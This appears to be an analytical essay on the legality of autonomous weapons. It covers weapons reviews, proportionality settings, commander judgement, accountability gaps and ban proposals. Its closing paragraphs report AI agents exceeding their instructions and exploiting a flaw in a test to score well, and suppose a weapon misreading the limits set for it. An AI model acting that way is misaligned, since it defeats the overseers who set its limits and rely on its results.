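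In 2012 Thurnher had treated military necessity as one of four tests, but the joint article does not treat it as a separate test. Schmitt and Thurnher saw it as a principle that underlies the whole law of armed conflict and that the specific rules already reflect. An object counts as a military objective only if attacking it offers a military advantage, so a further test of necessity would add nothing.

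This is tidier but does not address the practical problem Human Rights Watch had raised under that heading. In its example, a robot sentry shoots an intruder, who falls. The intruder may be faking, lightly wounded and easy to capture, or too badly hurt to be a threat, and the robot has to decide whether to shoot again. Schmitt and Thurnher called this a poor example because lawyers disagree about whether soldiers must capture an enemy when they can. But lawyers agree that someone too badly hurt to fight must not be attacked, and the sentry would still have to recognise such a person.

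### What a legal review covers

States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher thought that customary law also requires the United States to review a new weapon before using it. American policy went further and required two reviews of an autonomous weapon, one before formal development and another before the armed forces received it. Human Rights Watch wanted reviews to start at the design stage, because states become reluctant to abandon a weapon once they have invested in it.

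The reviewer checks whether any specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether an attacker can direct it at a military target. The reviewer considers only the weapon's normal or expected use. Proportionality and precautions are generally left out, because they depend on the circumstances of each attack.

This division makes sense for a rifle, but less so for a weapon whose software contains part of the legal judgement. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, people set the limits of a non-adjustable weapon while developing it. Those limits would include its ceiling on civilian deaths, so a reviewer who ignored proportionality would approve the weapon without examining the ceiling. Schmitt and Thurnher wanted reviewers to consider proportionality only where civilian harm was inevitable and predictable, as with malware written for a particular attack. Reviewers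 should also consider it when a weapon has a fixed ceiling on civilian deaths.

Reviewers also need evidence that the weapon works. Schmitt and Thurnher said lawyers would have to work closely with engineers to understand the tests, but thought the problem was much the same for other complicated weapons. They also expected future autonomous weapons to learn from their surroundings. This makes the problem harder, because a weapon that has learned something new may no longer behave as it did in its tests. They accepted that a weapon must be reviewed again after any significant modification, but did not say whether learning counts as one.

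Human Rights Watch had questioned how carefully the United States reviewed modified weapons. The Judge Advocate General's office had reportedly said that the armed Predator needed no new review because the drone and its Hellfire missile had each passed one separately. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that American review policy now covered complete systems and significant modifications, and they declined to discuss individual cases.

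Wood argues that a weapon need only be predictable enough for the mission, and that less predictable weapons therefore have fewer lawful uses. This standard is sensible, but it makes the legality of each use depend heavily on test results. The Pentagon recognised this difficulty in its 2012 directive, which required realistic tests that include possible enemy actions. Even so, a real enemy may deceive a weapon in ways the testers did not think of.

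The two sides also disagreed about the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Human Rights Watch wanted reviewers to apply it, and cited a survey in which more than half of participants found killing by autonomous robots unacceptable. Schmitt and Thurnher answered that existing treaties and custom leave very little for the clause to cover. Their answer depends on rules written with human attackers in mind being adequate for machines, which is one of the points the critics dispute.

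### The dispute since 2013

Thurnher's conclusion became slightly more modest over time. In 2012 he thought autonomous targeting would be lawful in "most" circumstances. In the 2014 chapter he wrote of "many" scenarios and expected that the weapons would be unable to comply with the law on some complex battlefields. In *Feasible Precautions in Attack and Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he again concluded that their use would probably be lawful in "many" circumstances, but accepted that the concerns about precautions were valid.

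Later writers have had real weapons to discuss. Trabucco and Heller reported in 2022 that Russia and Ukraine had both used drones with autonomous functions, though it was unclear whether any had attacked without human supervision. Heller (2023) thought autonomous weapons would inevitably be everywhere on the battlefield. According to Wood, most autonomous weapons in use or development are designed to destroy equipment such as missiles, ships and tanks. The Scud argument applies well to these weapons, since an attacker can clearly use them in some places without endangering civilians.

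Weapons that target people remain much more controversial. Trabucco and Heller note that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to rule them out because deciding who is protected requires difficult human judgements about conduct and intent. Wood replies that critics are again confusing weapons with their uses, a mistake they had mostly avoided for a few years after Schmitt's 2013 essay.

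*Crimes of Dispassion* objects on moral grounds that arguments for autonomous weapons as a more humane alternative too often rest on an idealised picture of war. It holds that the weapons dehumanise their targets and make killing routine, which weakens their users' moral restraint. This would not make a weapon unlawful in itself, but it is a serious problem for Schmitt and Thurnher's safeguards, which depend on commanders choosing cautious settings. An army losing a war could raise the limit on civilian deaths and persuade itself that the new limit was reasonable.

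## Who judges, who is responsible, and whether to ban the weapons

Schmitt and Thurnher's safeguards depend on people choosing the right settings before a weapon attacks. Despite the title of their article, they concluded that humans are "never really" out of the loop, because people still make every judgment the law requires, only earlier.

### Judgment before the attack

Someone makes the first judgment by setting the weapon's limits on doubt and civilian harm during development, just before launch or by remote control. Schmitt and Thurnher compared these limits to rules of engagement. They expected armies to set them more strictly than the law requires, because no human would be watching.

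They regarded the commander's order to send the weapon into battle as the decisive moment. The commander has to understand the values programmed into the weapon as well as its range and blast radius. Whether the order was reasonable depends on how much of its surroundings the weapon could assess and how accurately, and on how fast those surroundings were changing.

This answers the objection that machines cannot make value judgments, but it defines being in the loop very broadly. By that standard, a landmine also has a human in the loop, because whoever laid it made a judgment about who would step on it, though that judgment may be badly wrong ten years later. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that mines could count as autonomous weapons if "select" means no more than "trigger".

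Schmitt and Thurnher saw that time was critical. A pilot can sometimes reconsider a strike until the moment of impact, but an autonomous weapon can keep operating after people can no longer change its settings. The longer it does so, the greater the risk of results the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable the order to use it. Their example was "pattern of life" analysis, in which intelligence staff study the routines of people in an area. If those routines change after launch, the weapon attacks based on outdated information.

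The effect can be large for the weapon that flags 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians. If a commander launches it into an area with 90 fighters and 10 civilians, more than 99 per cent of the people it flags will be fighters. If 900 refugees then arrive overnight, about one in three of the people it flags will be civilians, even though its sensors work as well as before.

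Schmitt and Thurnher hoped operators could adjust future weapons remotely when they heard of displaced civilians. They admitted in a footnote that this is less likely underwater or where the enemy jams communications, so in those settings the launch will probably be the last chance for human judgment.

Existing weapons already involve a delay between a decision and its effect. Schmitt and Thurnher mentioned an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which can take hours to arrive. But people choose a cruise missile's target before launch, and a target such as a bunker will still be there when the missile reaches it. A weapon that searches for vehicles or people depends on far more of the situation staying the same after the decision to use it.

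The Pentagon's 2012 directive addressed the problem by requiring an autonomous weapon to finish its attacks within a time consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get human input before continuing. The rule is sensible but sets no maximum time, so a commander can still order a long patrol.

Thurnher returned to the subject in a 2016 chapter on targeting. He expected people to make many important targeting decisions earlier and farther from the front, and thought states would have to change their procedures to match. He cited the opposing view of the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, who held that a human must make the final decision to kill at or very near the moment of impact. He limited the chapter to international armed conflicts, which are mainly wars between states, so it left out most insurgencies, where decisions made far away and in advance are especially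 likely to go wrong.

### Calm decisions and old information

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, treats early judgment as an advantage. Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, whereas real soldiers in combat rely on fast, intuitive thinking that is prone to bias. Training does not solve this problem; in one test Heller cites, experienced anti-air warfare officers showed the same biases as trainees. People who program or activate a weapon beforehand have time to deliberate and are less likely to be exhausted or angry.

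Many critics want "meaningful human control" over each attack. One common definition requires a person who fully understands the situation, has time to deliberate and can call off the attack. Heller doubts that people can do this. Operators tend to trust a reliable machine too much, and warning them that it may be wrong does not help. Some trust it too little, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they ignored their ship's correct data. Operators also struggle to stay alert while monitoring a screen, and nobody could follow a fast-moving swarm's every choice.

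This evidence supports Thurnher's 2012 warning that a human check could become a rubber stamp. Human Rights Watch had the same worry about guns that shoot down incoming rockets, because their operators may have half a second to overrule the computer.

Heller prefers "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from the researcher M. L. Cummings. Before an attack, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers.

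An officer who sets a weapon's limits on Monday has time to think but cannot know that refugees will arrive on Thursday, while a tired soldier on the spot can see them. The officer's calm decision would usually be better than the soldier's frightened one if both had the same information. Certification can establish how well a weapon recognises trucks, but not whether a road will still be free of civilians when the weapon gets there.

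A related objection from the International Committee of the Red Cross is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, where or when, and so arguably does not intend each specific attack. Heller replies that older weapons work the same way. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range when a helicopter fires it at a sonar contact. This is a good answer to the general objection, but a torpedo soon runs out of fuel and searches where there are few civilians. It is a precedent for autonomous weapons with similar limits, but a much weaker one for a drone that spends days over a town.

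### Who answers for the weapon

Human Rights Watch argued that punishing unlawful killings deters future ones and gives victims a sense of justice, but that autonomous weapons would leave nobody suitable to punish. Commanders are liable for a subordinate's war crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. But a commander may not foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, may be unable to reprogram it in the field, and cannot meaningfully punish it afterwards.

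Programmers cannot predict everything the weapon will do either, and convicting them would require proof of intent. Manufacturers are not usually liable for how armies use their products, and few war victims could sue one in a foreign court. The organisation accepted that the law would cover a commander who knew of the danger to civilians and recklessly used the weapon anyway.

In 2012 Thurnher argued that the law does not require anyone to be personally accountable for mistakes or violations on the battlefield. He thought the state would probably be responsible instead, as it would if a sophisticated mine malfunctioned and injured a civilian. He relied on the Geneva Conventions' rule that states may not absolve themselves of liability for grave breaches, the most serious violations.

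His answer is too broad. Under the same conventions, states must search for people who commit grave breaches and bring them to trial, so the law does require personal accountability for the worst crimes. That rule does not cover his example of a faulty mine, because grave breaches are deliberate acts and the fault is an accident.

In 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that humans "will always be accountable" for the use of autonomous weapons. Anyone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for them. An operator commits the crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters into an area where they mix. Superiors are liable if they ordered the attack, or knew of it and did nothing. The central passage on commanders comes almost word for word from Schmitt's February essay, so the change from Thurnher's earlier answer may come more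 from Schmitt than from Thurnher reconsidering it.

The two answers are compatible only if "always" means that somebody always decides to use the weapon and can be held responsible for that decision. But the joint article's examples of criminal liability involve people who intended a crime, ignored a danger or failed in their duty as superiors. It identifies nobody as criminally liable when a reasonable decision has a terrible result, and Thurnher had openly accepted in 2012 that there might be nobody.

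### An error nobody intended

Suppose an army tests a weapon thoroughly and sends it to destroy tanks on a plain where it has good reason to expect no civilians. An unforeseen combination of dust and low sun makes a combine harvester look like a tank to the sensors, and the weapon kills a farming family. Under the 2013 account, nobody is criminally responsible, because nobody knew of the danger or ignored it.

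Thurnher's 2012 answer does not clearly help the family either. Under the law of armed conflict, whether an attack was lawful depends on what the attackers could reasonably have expected. If the army took every feasible precaution, there may have been no violation, and that law might not oblige the state to compensate the relatives, though it could still choose to.

Heller accepts that this gap exists but points out that it also exists with human soldiers. Wind may carry bombs aimed at a military base into nearby houses, or a soldier may honestly mistake a Red Cross ambulance for a tank. Neither the bombardier nor the soldier has committed a war crime, even if the soldier was grossly negligent. The gap therefore counts against autonomous weapons only if they make such errors more often than people do. This is a fair test, but there is little evidence yet on how their error rates compare.

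Heller would also hold more people responsible than Schmitt and Thurnher, who thought designers were liable only if they had specifically designed the weapon to commit a war crime. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of officers. If the programmer knew about the fault and the commander did not, a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. Heller's view is better here, because a programmer who knowingly leaves a commander unaware of a lethal fault is more to blame than one who overlooked it.

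Critics also fear that the many people involved will blame one another. Heller answers that the weapon's records may show who gave which instructions. A court can also sometimes convict a commander without identifying the subordinate who committed the crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it is enough to show that the culprit belonged to a group under the commander's control.

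Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that any recklessness would lead to accountability through existing mechanisms. But a reckless operator might escape conviction, because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and Heller notes that customary law accepts recklessness only in some cases.

Heller's best reassurance is that after one accident, a commander can no longer claim to be surprised by the same fault. This works only if investigators can discover what went wrong. Anderson and colleagues warn that people may be unable to predict what a complex system will do, or even to reconstruct what it did. They do not think this rules out using such systems, since operators already rely on equipment whose inner workings they do not understand. A general grasp of a weapon's abilities and limits may be enough to decide when to launch it, but investigators would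 need to know more to explain why it attacked a harvester.

### Whether to ban them

Schmitt and Thurnher thought a ban was premature because no fully autonomous weapon had moved past the design stage and critics were guessing what one would be like. They also argued that a ban could cause more civilian deaths. Suppose a strike by a crewed aircraft would kill five civilians, while an autonomous weapon would kill two. If the five deaths are not excessive and a treaty has banned the autonomous weapon, the attacker may lawfully send the aircraft, killing three more civilians than the autonomous weapon would have.

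Schmitt and Thurnher also predicted that states would not agree to a ban, because states balance military need against humanitarian concerns when they make the law of war and would not give up a promising weapon before learning what it could do. The only recent precedent they found for banning a weapon before anyone had fielded it was the 1995 ban on lasers that permanently blind people. States gave up little by agreeing to that ban, since lasers that blind temporarily can generally serve the same purpose.

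Anderson and colleagues, one of whom had headed the Israeli military's international law department, added that a ban would be hard to enforce. A weapon with a human supervisor can be almost identical to one without, so an outside observer would struggle to tell them apart. Engineers could probably also reprogram a supervised weapon to work without supervision. States that refused to join the ban, or joined and cheated, would gain an advantage.

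Human Rights Watch wanted states to act soon because armed forces were investing more and more in robotic weapons, and it feared they would later resist giving them up. Its proposed ban would have covered weapons whose supervisors had too little time or too many machines to supervise properly, though it admitted that drawing this line needed more study.

The difficulty of enforcement is also a reason to act early. If a software change can remove the supervisor, a government that buys thousands of supervised drones can later turn them into fully autonomous ones. A treaty negotiated at that point would have to limit weapons that armies already owned and relied on.

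In April 2013, Christof Heyns, the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, proposed a compromise under which each state would suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until an international framework for them existed. The proposal is consistent with the argument that a ban is premature, since people who know too little about a weapon to ban it may also know too little to field it. But a halt to testing would have kept states from learning how well the weapons worked, and a moratorium is no easier to enforce than a ban.

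### The forecasts and what followed

Schmitt and Thurnher expected the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop because of practical pressures. The 2012 directive already permitted this in some cases. It allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they did not select people as targets. It also allowed autonomous weapons to use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Other autonomous weapons needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before use.

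The directive was stricter about semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, which were not allowed to choose new targets if they lost contact with their operators. Thurnher wanted fully autonomous weapons to find new targets despite jamming, but the Pentagon had rejected that ability for these semi-autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, more than ten years after the first version. The new version still allowed fully autonomous weapons and still required senior approval for them. The definition of an autonomous weapon hardly changed. "Human-supervised" became "operator-supervised", which looks like only a change of wording.

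The claim that such weapons existed only as designs is out of date. Heller reported in 2023 that weapons with a fully autonomous mode had been used in offensives in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Both sides in Ukraine had them too. Russia's Lancet drone circles an area and can attack a preselected target without human intervention, and Ukraine's Punisher can attack with the help of a smaller reconnaissance drone.

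It was still unclear whether either had attacked without supervision, and a drone that attacks only a target someone has already chosen may be semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Even with these doubts, the reason Schmitt and Thurnher gave for calling a ban premature no longer holds.

Their prediction about diplomacy has proved more accurate. States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed the subject at length in May 2014, and a major theme was requiring a minimum of human control. In October 2022 seventy states, including the United States and Britain, issued a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Heller counts the statement as support for a treaty against weapons without meaningful human control, but notes that the states disagreed about what such control requires.

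He probably overstates American support, since the United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures to a new treaty. In November 2026 governments in Geneva decided to start drafting international rules but left open whether the rules would be binding.

Schmitt and Thurnher have therefore been right so far that states were unlikely to agree on a ban. They also thought no state was likely to seriously consider one until the weapons' effects were better understood, and that claim now looks too strong.

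Schmitt and Thurnher were also confident that robots would not "go rogue", and they dismissed the idea of a machine "taking on a life of its own" as a Hollywood invention. They did accept that an autonomous weapon could malfunction, like a missile that loses its guidance, or that an enemy could hack it.

Software can also go wrong without a breakdown or a hacker. Reports in 2026 described AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, exceeding their instructions. An agent can do this by, for example, exploiting a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task its designers intended.

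None of these agents was a weapon, and the incidents have little bearing on a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles. They are more relevant to the future weapons Schmitt and Thurnher expected, which would have general artificial intelligence and learn from their surroundings. Such a weapon might pursue its commander's mission but misread the limits on it. In Schmitt and Thurnher's account, people exercise judgment by setting those limits, so a weapon that misread them could leave people out of the loop even if nobody had hacked it and no part had failed.
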